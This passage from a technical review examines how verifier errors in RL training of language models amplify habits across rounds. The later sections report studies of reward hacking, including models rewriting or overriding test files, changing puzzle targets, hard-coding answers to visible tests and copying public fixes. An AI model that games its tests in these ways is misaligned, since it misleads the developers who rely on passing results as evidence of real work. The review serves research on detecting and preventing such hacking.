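The largest loss in the study was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1. J therefore does not predict how large the loss from noise will be for a given model and training budget. Part of the loss may also come from the training setup. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, and omitted clipping, which limits how far each update can move the model. Restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about six points.

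If noise only slows learning, more computation should make up for it. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested this by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems. They added false positives and false negatives at controlled rates and varied the number of answers per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted even with many more answers, and each increase helped less than the one before. This is evidence against using more samples to compensate for a bad verifier. It is weaker evidence against the mean-field prediction, because that prediction already says that more answers per prompt reduce chance fluctuations but don't speed up learning on average. Training for longer would test it more directly.

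Mitsuhashi and colleagues also found that false negatives hurt more than false positives, the opposite of the result on Python problems. Both results fit the J/σ formula if their models already solved most of the math problems, because false negatives slow learning more when most answers are correct.

### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that this kind of training tolerates noise. They reexamined a dataset of math problems from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) in which every answer key was supposed to be wrong. The keys were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked as incorrect. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct, because the original key was incomplete or the checker missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed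 16.4% of the data using GPT-5 Pro, a GPT-5 judge and manual checks, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

After training on the cleaned set of wrong keys, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored nine points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, and no better than when it was rewarded for any answer in the right format. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training. When half the keys were wrong, algorithms designed to tolerate noise performed about as well as ordinary GRPO and more than three points below training on clean data.

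These errors are far from random, because a verifier with a wrong key rejects every correct answer and accepts only answers that repeat a particular mistake the same model has already made. Suppose that on one problem the model gives the correct answer 50% of the time, the mistake in the key 20% of the time, and other wrong answers 30% of the time. The verifier accepts none of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so the TPR is 0%, the FPR is 40%, and J is −0.4. If a correct verifier's verdicts were instead flipped at random 40% of the time, J would be +0.2.

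The errors also correlate with the habit. If the mistake comes from a habitual misreading of the problem, wrong answers that share the misreading pass and other wrong answers fail, so training reinforces the misreading. Zhu and Kang describe a similar loop of confirmation bias, in which the model earns rewards by exploiting its existing flaws and explores correct reasoning less.

Mistakes in real datasets can also lower accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. They argue that random flips are a poor model of such errors, because a rule-based verifier with a wrong answer key makes the same mistake every time. Experiments with random flips therefore measure the effect of habit-independent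 errors, but not how common such errors are in practice.

Their criticism applies to the experiments with supposedly wrong keys, but it does not explain another result from the same earlier paper, in which the rewards used no answer key.

### Random rewards that still raise a habit

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The model had a habit of writing solutions as computer code without running it. The share of answers showing this habit rose from 65% to more than 90% under spurious rewards, which carry little or no information about correctness.

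A random reward accepts traces with and without the habit at the same rate, so A₁ equals A₀ and J is zero. The covariance identity then predicts no change except drift. Moving a habit from 65% to 90% in a single round of filtering would require an acceptance ratio of almost 5.

Shao and colleagues attribute the rise to GRPO's clipping rule. The rule removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once the ratio of its new probability to its old one goes above 1 + ε, and the incentive to lower it further once the ratio goes below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, a token at 85% reaches the lower limit at 68% but would reach the upper limit only at 102%, which is impossible, so the rule can only stop pushes that lower its probability. A token at 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, and without clipping these pushes would cancel on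 average. With clipping, tokens the model already strongly prefers get a net push upward, and so do the habits they belong to.

This is compatible with the mean-field analysis, in which Rad and colleagues show that clipping has only a second-order effect in the learning rate, so it does not change the main direction of training when the steps are small. At J = 0 the main term disappears, and small effects such as clipping can determine where the model ends up.

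The gain in accuracy depended on the model. Qwen2.5-Math tends to answer correctly more often when it writes code, so writing code more often raised its scores. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

Other researchers dispute that clipping explains the higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues (2026) agree in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping under random rewards makes outputs more deterministic, but find that this alone is not enough to improve accuracy. They propose that accurate models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. Another explanation is that the models had seen the test problems during earlier training.

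Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that neither of these explanations fully accounts for. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so contamination is an unlikely cause. They also took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier one gained an average of 2.9 points over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. Both trained on the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so that number cannot explain the difference.

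Individual runs varied widely. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run went from 13.5% to 80%. A developer who tried random rewards once could easily see a large change or none.

These disagreements are about why accuracy rises. They don't settle how often clipping amplifies common habits in other models, but the Qwen result shows that a habit can grow even when the errors are unrelated to it. Fine-tuning on accepted samples has no clipping rule, so it avoids this particular bias. For reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues recommend adding runs with spurious rewards as a control. If a habit grows as much under random rewards as under the real verifier, its growth is not evidence that the verifier's errors favor it.

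## What happens over repeated rounds

If developers filter a model's traces, train on the accepted ones and repeat the process with the new model, the acceptance ratio multiplies the habit's odds again in every round. After t rounds,

qₜ/(1 − qₜ) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × (A₁/A₀)^t

Small biases therefore add up. At a ratio of 1.1, a habit goes from 5% of traces to half of them in about 31 rounds. At 1.93, the ratio of the uneven filter in the earlier example, it passes half in the fifth round. The filter with even errors has a ratio of 0.52, which nearly eliminates the same habit over the same period:

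| Rounds completed | Habit, even errors | Habit, uneven errors | Overall FPR, uneven errors | Traces accepted, uneven errors | Traces truly successful, uneven errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10% | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 9.2% | 15% | 50.6% | 47.2% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 16.4% | 24% | 53.7% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 36% | 58.5% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 42.2% | 50% | 64.9% | 37.3% |
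| 5 | 0.2% | 58.5% | 63% | 72.0% | 32.5% |

The uneven filter stays the same in every round, accepting 90% of failures with the habit and about 3% of other failures. Its overall false-positive rate climbs from 10% to 63%, and its J falls from 0.80 to 0.27, only because a growing share of failures have the habit. A developer who measured the error rate only at the start would miss this. The rise in the acceptance rate from 49% to 72% would even look like progress, although true success falls by a third.

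Something similar happens with real judges. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it judged got stronger, although no model was training against it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model did train against its judge, GPT-4o-mini. The reward from that judge rose sharply, while the reward from a reference panel improved much less and then leveled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

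### The assumption behind compounding

The table assumes that each new model reproduces the accepted mix of traces with and without the habit, and that the success rates and the filter's error rates within each group stay fixed. The assumption of fixed success rates matters most. After the first round, 96.5% of the accepted traces without the habit are truly successful, but in the calculation the next model still succeeds on only 50% of its traces without the habit. The calculation therefore describes a model that carries the habit over to new tasks but gets no better at solving them.

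If skill carried over perfectly instead, the filter would accept 87% of the second-round traces without the habit, and the acceptance ratio would drop from 1.93 to about 1.03. Keeping old data also slows the habit's growth. If developers add the same number of accepted traces each round and retrain on the whole pool, the habit reaches 21% after five rounds instead of 58%.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out the limit for exact reweighting. In their setup, a model produces K candidates, a user picks one with a probability that rises with its reward r, and the next model trains on the picks. As K becomes large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r, up to rescaling. After t rounds the weight is e^(tr), so many rounds of mild selection are equivalent to one round of strong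 selection. Reinforcement learning with a penalty β of 1/t gives the same weight.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises until its variance disappears. The model ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the original model did. This requires the original model to give those outputs some probability.

For a pass/fail filter, the probability of acceptance replaces e^r, so the process converges to the traces that the filter is most likely to accept. The uneven filter accepts 90% of all traces with the habit and 90% of the successes without it. Of 10,000 original traces, 500 have the habit and 4,750 are successes without it. Under exact reweighting, the habit would settle at 500 out of 5,250, or 9.5%, instead of passing 58% and continuing toward 100%. The two calculations agree on the first round and differ afterward only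 in whether the model's skill improves as the habit spreads.

An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows how far real training can depart from exact reweighting. The task was to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits, so copying it always passed. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on demonstrations, of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% failed the check. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds.

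Correct answers and copied hints earned the same reward, so exact reweighting would have preserved their starting proportions. Those were roughly equal if the model had learned the demonstrations faithfully. But after training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, and only 2.2% were correct. A likely reason is that copying works the same way on every prompt, while answering correctly requires applying the rules each time.

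Moya and colleagues also derive when such errors grow, for idealized training that follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate. They assume the verifier accepts every correct answer. The log odds of an accepted answer being wrong then change at the rate

a(1 − a)[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + f‖s_H − s_G‖²]

Here a is the acceptance rate and f is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The vectors s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions in parameter space that make accepted errors, correct answers and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The second term in the brackets is never negative, and it grows with f if the vectors stay the same, so accepted errors can speed up their own growth. The first term is negative when learning to answer correctly moves the model away from the accepted errors. It can then outweigh the second term.

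The share of accepted answers that are wrong at the start can therefore determine how correctness changes during training. In small simulations, correctness fell throughout training when that share was 50%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and kept rising when it was 10%.

### Convergence to the filter's own bias

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a case where the starting model has no lasting influence. A linear regression model estimates a set of coefficients, generates new data from its estimate, and refits on the points a verifier accepts. The verifier accepts points close to its own predictions, which come from coefficients that may be wrong.

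Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the verifier's coefficients if the number of accepted points grows without limit. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster, but to the same coefficients. With a slightly biased verifier, the estimate can improve at first because filtering removes noise, then get worse as the bias accumulates. Early gains are therefore weak evidence that further rounds will help.

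Their experiments with images of handwritten digits fit this pattern. Over 40 rounds, a model that started from 500 real images improved quickly and then leveled off when the verifier was strong. With weaker verifiers, it plateaued early or got worse. In a test on news summaries, the model also improved early and then plateaued, but the filter scored summaries against the correct references, so the result provides little evidence about biased filters.

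### Planted errors in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the most direct test of these ideas in language models, Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a variant of GRPO for up to 500 steps with four answers per problem. Each step used new problems, so a habit could spread only if it carried over to problems the model had not seen.

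Some of the planted errors were random. Others depended on the answer's format, its language, its distance from the correct value or the presence of a particular word. The table shows how often a single answer was correct on 500 new problems:

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
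| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, training is slower but ends near the result reached with a correct verifier. They say random errors cause delay, although OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. In a plateau, true success rises but stops well short of the result with a correct verifier, while in a collapse it falls.

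The two trigger words had such different effects because models answered differently with each one. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. Once nearly every answer passed, the advantages were zero and learning stopped. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code they could not run and made up its output. For the sum above, which equals 79.637, one model reported −33.0534.

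The Qwen model trained with "Certainly" kept most of its ability at the plateau. Given 16 attempts per problem, it solved 90.0% of problems, close to the 91.0% solved by the model trained without errors. The model trained with "python" solved 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training.

The "python" verifier made few errors at the start because the models seldom used the word, so J was positive. The mean-field analysis by Rad and colleagues would then predict slower learning, but it assumes fixed error rates, and these rose as the models used the word more often. The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

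### Conditional advantage and starting frequency

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues use conditional advantage, the measure mentioned earlier. For a trigger t, it is

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(yᵢ)

The sum runs over the set Sₜ of answers with the trigger, and A* is the advantage that a correct verifier would give. In a single large group of answers, C equals (1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the correct rewards. C is therefore positive when the habit goes with success and negative when it goes with failure. In the two-filter example, the habit's conditional advantage is −0.57.

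Their experiments with three-token triggers cover 51 training runs of OLMo, each with a different phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5 to 15% of the original model's answers. Four of them show the range of results:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | True success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
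| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread and led to plateaus, whether they were common or rare at the start. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapses if they were common but did little harm if they were rare. "Let me verify" disappeared from the answers, but "reason step by" led the model to repeat the prompt over and over without giving an answer.

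Gupta and Joshi say that the drop in accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and starting frequency. These four phrases don't fit that pattern, since "let me verify" has a negative product and ended with the highest success rate. The two quantities seem to matter separately. The boundary between harmless and harmful phrases is uncertain because each phrase had only one run and a time limit cut 18 of the runs short.

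The overall error rate also predicted the outcome poorly when the verifier accepted answers near the correct value. Egashira and colleagues removed half of the accepted range, so the wrong answers the verifier accepted were either all too high or all too low. This verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start, but true success was lower in the end, especially for OLMo. The researchers attribute this to one-sided errors training the model to overestimate or underestimate, whereas errors on both sides don't push it in either direction.

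### Why false negatives mostly delayed learning

When a verifier systematically rejects certain correct answers (false negatives), filtering favors traces that avoid whatever triggers the error. As the model learns to avoid the trigger, the verifier makes fewer of these errors, and the answers it accepts are still correct. False positives become more frequent instead, because the model moves toward wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

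The verifier that rejected every correct answer in English started with a false-negative rate near 100%. The rate fell quickly once the models found ways around the rule, and arithmetic then improved, though after a longer delay than with the format rule. Rejecting correct answers that lacked the common math format did more harm, leaving OLMo at 84.6% instead of 93.5%. If a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, the model has no signal to learn from there and no way around the error.

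### Mixing in outside data

Developers can limit compounding by adding data that the filter did not select, such as human work or traces from the original model. Suppose a share s of each round's training data consists of accepted traces and the rest comes from a fixed outside source, where the habit has frequency q_out. The habit's next frequency is then

(1 − s)q_out + s × qA₁/Ā

With the uneven filter's ratio of 1.93, and the habit in 5% of the outside data, its frequency settles at these levels:

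| Share of outside data | Habit's final frequency |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 5.5% |

A little outside data stops the habit from taking over completely but leaves it very common. While the habit is rare, each round multiplies its frequency by about s × A₁/A₀, so it can persist if this product is above one. Even outside data free of the habit would have to make up more than 48% of the training data to eliminate it, or more than 80% at an acceptance ratio of 5.

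Image experiments show the same contrast. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on pictures that a classifier labeled with high confidence. The selection rule didn't specify a preferred class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the mix stayed roughly even.

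*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that users come to prefer what the model already produces. In simulations that started with a preference for airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of images to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the starting preference was for cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90% real images in every round, both versions stayed close to an even mix.

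Wei and colleagues prove that enough outside data leads to a single outcome regardless of the starting point. However, at the settings of their main experiment, the theorem's condition would limit selected images to less than one in ten billion, which they acknowledge is conservative. The stability at 90% is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem does not cover. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from deliberately bad selection.

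Selecting with several conflicting preferences can also prevent collapse without any outside data. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two preferences that favor clearly different outputs, with each applied to a fixed share of the selections. The model then converges to a mixture of the two kinds of output in close to those shares. In the paper's image experiments, an even split preserved much of the variety, but a 30/70 split lost nearly as much as a single preference did. For a habit, this would help only if some raters penalize what others reward, so adding raters with the same bias would not help.

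### What stops a habit from growing

Verifier errors cannot amplify a habit that never appears during training. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote the word during training, and its results were similar to those with a correct verifier. Some habits are also hard for a model to produce consistently. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell in a particular range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30%, and the errors only delayed training. Errors scattered over unrelated wrong answers also give a model little to generalize from. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), faulty tests rewarded some wrong programs, but training did not detectably strengthen the model's preference for them.

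Being rare does little to stop a habit from spreading when the acceptance ratio is high. At a ratio of 1.93, a habit found in one trace out of 10,000 takes 14 rounds to reach half of all traces, while a habit that starts at 5% takes about five. The rarer habit may disappear by chance before then. If each round samples 10,000 traces, there is a 41% chance that the first round's accepted traces contain no example of it.

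A habit can also stop spreading if it actually lowers the success rate, and this reduction may grow as the model improves. If traces without the habit came to succeed 90% of the time, the uneven filter's ratio would fall from 1.93 to 1.11. On tasks where those traces succeed only 10% of the time, the ratio would be about 7.5. The same bias therefore amplifies the habit much more on tasks the model still usually fails.

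This may help explain what happened when Egashira and colleagues made the "python" error less reliable. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model's success fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error, and training was close to normal.

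The acceptance rates explain the difference better than low conditional advantage, the reason Gupta and Joshi give. Low conditional advantage can't explain it, because it was just as low when the trigger always worked and the models collapsed. Exploiting an error that works half the time stops being the better option once other answers succeed more than half the time, whereas no other answer can do better than an error that always works. But the models initially succeeded only about 20% of the time, well below 50%, so based on the acceptance rates alone, we would expect some exploitation early in training. The trigger's rarity and the small groups of four answers may have prevented it.

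The habit also stops growing when the filter has nothing left to select. This happens when almost every trace has the habit, because q(1 − q) is then close to zero. It also happens when the filter accepts almost every trace, because GRPO's advantages disappear and the habit stays at whatever level it has reached. The verifier that accepted answers near the correct value was accepting almost everything by about step 50, when its false-positive rate was close to 100%. By then the reward was almost perfect, and the models had largely stopped learning arithmetic.

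## Tests that accept hacks and wrong programs

In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues chose which wrong answers the verifier would accept. Test suites for real code have unplanned errors. A wrong program can pass because no test covers the case it gets wrong. The model can also change the check itself, for example by rewriting the test file to report success whatever the program does.

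When a model can change the tests that check its program, the false positives this produces all share the habit of rewriting tests. A trace that successfully rewrites the tests passes whether or not its program works, so the acceptance rate for traces with the habit, A₁, is close to 1. The acceptance ratio is then close to 1/A₀, where A₀ is the rate for other traces, and it is largest on hard tasks. Suppose the habit starts in 1.2% of traces and the other traces don't improve. The habit reaches half of all traces in five rounds if the others pass 40% of the time, and in 86 rounds if they pass 95% of the time.

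Rewriting the tests helps a model pass only if the rewrite works, however, and clumsy rewrites often fail. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-8B edit the test file and told it to get a passing result by any means. On held-out problems, 2,478 traces contained a shortcut, almost always a change to the tests, but only 333 of them (13%) passed the visible tests while failing hidden ones. Many of the failed attempts had emptied the test file. Filtering keeps the edits that work, so a model can get better at tampering during training. In an experiment by Wu and Tang, cited by Gupta and Joshi, the model's early attempts to overwrite the evaluator failed and it gave up, but it later tried again and succeeded. One model ended up hacking in 99.9% of its answers.

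A test suite that checks too little doesn't inherently favor one habit. The wrong programs it accepts may have nothing in common, or they may share a shortcut, such as hard-coding the answers to the visible tests.

### How often test suites accept wrong programs

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models try to pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks with patches that don't solve the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the reference fix and counted a task as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the fix. A stricter count includes only differences on inputs that the task description mentions, because two correct fixes can differ on other inputs.

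| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and on whether passing "exploits" are compared with the reference fix. When the attacker had not seen that fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the fix itself.

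These audits measure what a test suite accepts when a model is trying to fool it. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead studied what a model submits when trying to solve the task. They collected 1,854 distinct passing patches that Qwen3.5-9B wrote for tasks from SWE-Gym, a training collection built from GitHub issues. At least 26.1% were false positives, and another 37.3% remained undetermined. They counted a patch as a false positive only if two judge models rated it wrong and a script showed that it had broken something that worked before. The share of false positives was between 19% and 36% at every difficulty level.

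Wrong patches also end up in published training data. Developers fine-tuned SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent, only on traces that passed their tests, and Rajan examined traces from that set. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, a judge model labeled 6.9% as wrong, and other reviews by models gave figures from 6.4% to 10.5%. The same method gave 5.4% for traces from R2E-Gym and 2.3% for a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, but no person checked any of these labels.

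Some of the wrong patches were clearly hacks. One added a special case for the exact path in the test, and another recognized the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. Others were ordinary mistakes, such as a registry that loaded only 400 of 589 components. In the Open-SWE-Traces sample, seven of the nine wrong patches were incomplete or broke something else, and the other two passed because the tests checked only unrelated work. A training set can therefore contain many false positives but few examples of any one habit.

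Models can also get around the checks in deployed benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes repairs to a benchmark of 731 software tasks. A frontier model had solved 351 of them by copying reference solutions from GitHub, and it still solved only 237 of those once the developers blocked access. The copied patches were correct, so they count as false positives only if success means that the model worked out the fix. But copying is a habit that passes on any task with a public solution. The developers removed network access and the project history that revealed the fix. They also replaced an instruction not to edit tests with a verifier that undoes such edits before grading. These changes do not help when the tests check too little, and Rajan still found exploits for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark.

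### A few hacks in the training data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a filter accepts traces that change the test used to check them. Each problem gives a few numbers and a target, which the model must reach with arithmetic, using every number once. The model receives a solution file and a test file, and returns both. A trace passes if the returned test reports success. The researchers also check each answer against the original problem, which gives every trace an exact gold label. They define a hack as a trace that passes the returned test but is wrong according to the gold label.

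The researchers collected about 16,000 traces from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the filter. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it occasionally cheated unprompted. About 1.2% of the kept traces, fewer than 200, were hacks. Filtering barely raised that share: about 97% of all traces passed, so even if every hack passed, the share rose by a factor of at most about 1.03. The filter failed to remove the hacks, but most of the amplification came later.

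Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, without fine-tuning on these traces. Two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though they too could have edited the test. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on the kept traces and repeated the reinforcement learning on new problems.

All six models still had hacking rates near zero after fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90%, and both models hacked in more than 96% of answers in the final evaluation. Their true success fell as hacking spread. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain why Llama-3.1-8B rarely hacked, but they did not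 test this.

To check whether the hacks were responsible, they removed the hacks from the data and repeated the whole procedure with Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero, and true success reached about 78%, the highest of any remedy they tried. The two procedures differed only in those few traces, which is good evidence that the traces caused the later hacking in this model. The result doesn't show that clean data always prevents hacking, since two of the eight models had learned to hack without any demonstrations, and other models have done so after training on correctly labeled data.

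The demonstrations also seem to have taught a particular way to cheat. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's hacks overrode the test function. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach and left the test file untouched. When asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

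### How many hacks are enough

Khalifa and colleagues next varied the share of hacks while keeping the fine-tuning set at 2,000 traces. They used three models of about 3 billion parameters. The table gives approximate hacking rates late in reinforcement learning:

| Model | 5% of traces are hacks | 10% or 20% are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
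| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

A larger share of hacks in the training traces made hacking start earlier in all three models, but it raised the final level only in the two Qwen models. The share of hacks also seems to matter more than the number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked far more after training on 2,000 traces with 100 hacks than on 15,599 traces with nearly 190, though the larger set also contained many more honest solutions.

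The test did not include fine-tuning on data without hacks, so the result for Qwen2.5-3B is hard to interpret. That model had reached a hacking rate of about 60% without any fine-tuning, so the 19% rate with fine-tuning is a decline. The honest 95% of the fine-tuning data may have reduced hacking more than the hacks increased it.

In another test, Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a hack by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A hack still earned more reward than an honest failure, yet the hacking rate in Qwen2.5-7B fell below 20% and true success kept improving. As with the less reliable planted errors, this is probably because honest attempts came to earn more reward.

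Hacking also spread to tasks outside the training environment. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a judge model checked solutions that passed the visible tests for hard-coded answers. The share of these solutions with hard-coded answers rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after training, and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The judge agreed with human labels only moderately to substantially, so the exact rates are uncertain. Hard-coding answers differs from the techniques these models had practiced, which were overriding a test or changing a target, so they may have learned a broader tendency to aim for the test result.

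### Weak tests that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an experiment with tests that check too little. The experiment used 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a standard collection with about three tests per problem. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Models trained with GRPO for 400 steps on either the original or the extended tests, with five random seeds for each and all other settings the same. The main results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and the experiment was repeated with two other small models.

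During training, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the extended tests. But on 292 held-out problems, all scored with the extended tests, models trained on the extended tests finished only 0.20 points ahead (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The weaker original tests inflated the training reward but did not make the model detectably worse.

A full audit of the 2,821 apparent false positives, programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, found real bugs in 47.6% of them. Most of the others failed because an extended test was wrong, used an invalid input, required a particular convention or timed out. For the two other models, the share with real bugs was 45.4% (DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B) and 62.8% (Llama-3.2-1B).

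These errors also did not become more common during training. In the first quarter, 14.5% of the rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter, a difference that chance could explain. New 800-step runs with the two other models also showed no increase. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek-Coder, because the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

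The share stayed flat, as exact reweighting predicts when correct and wrong programs earn the same reward. Wrong programs could still have become more common if they were easier to learn, as copied hints were in the experiment by Moya and colleagues.

An audit before training also predicted where the errors would occur. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the audit measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the extended ones. Across problems, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the same share among programs rewarded during training. The correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.70 for Llama. On the 77 problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests for 18 problems would remove about half of these errors.

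The audit works because training mostly rewarded mistakes that the models were already making. Among programs that passed the original tests, the untrained models produced the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models did for 9 of 11 persistent errors.

### Why one experiment found hacking and the other did not

These results seem to conflict. In Countdown-Code, fewer than 200 hacks in the fine-tuning data led two models to hack almost all the time. On MBPP, about 15% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, yet training did no measurable harm.

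One explanation is that the MBPP errors shared no habit, so they could persist on single tasks without spreading to others. In the largest group of persistent errors, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different, and a search for signs of hacking found none. A program that mishandles one problem is no use on the next, so rewarding it teaches the model little about other problems. Overriding the test function, by contrast, works on every Countdown problem, so each success makes the model more likely to do it on the others. Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction between false positives that a model can learn to trigger and those it cannot.

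This is an interpretation, because neither experiment varied whether the errors shared a habit. Programs that differ in their code could still share something subtler, such as ignoring unusual inputs. The experiments also differed in other ways. The models that hacked most in Countdown-Code had 7 to 8 billion parameters and had seen demonstrations of cheating, while the MBPP models had 1 to 1.5 billion and had seen none. Training raised the main MBPP model's held-out scores by only two to three points under either suite, which limited how far any habit could spread. The MBPP experiment did not test larger models, longer programs or much longer training.

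If the explanation is right, a verifier that the model cannot edit should still amplify a habit when one shortcut works on many tasks. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Their logic puzzles describe several trains and state which go east. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." The verifier checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one.

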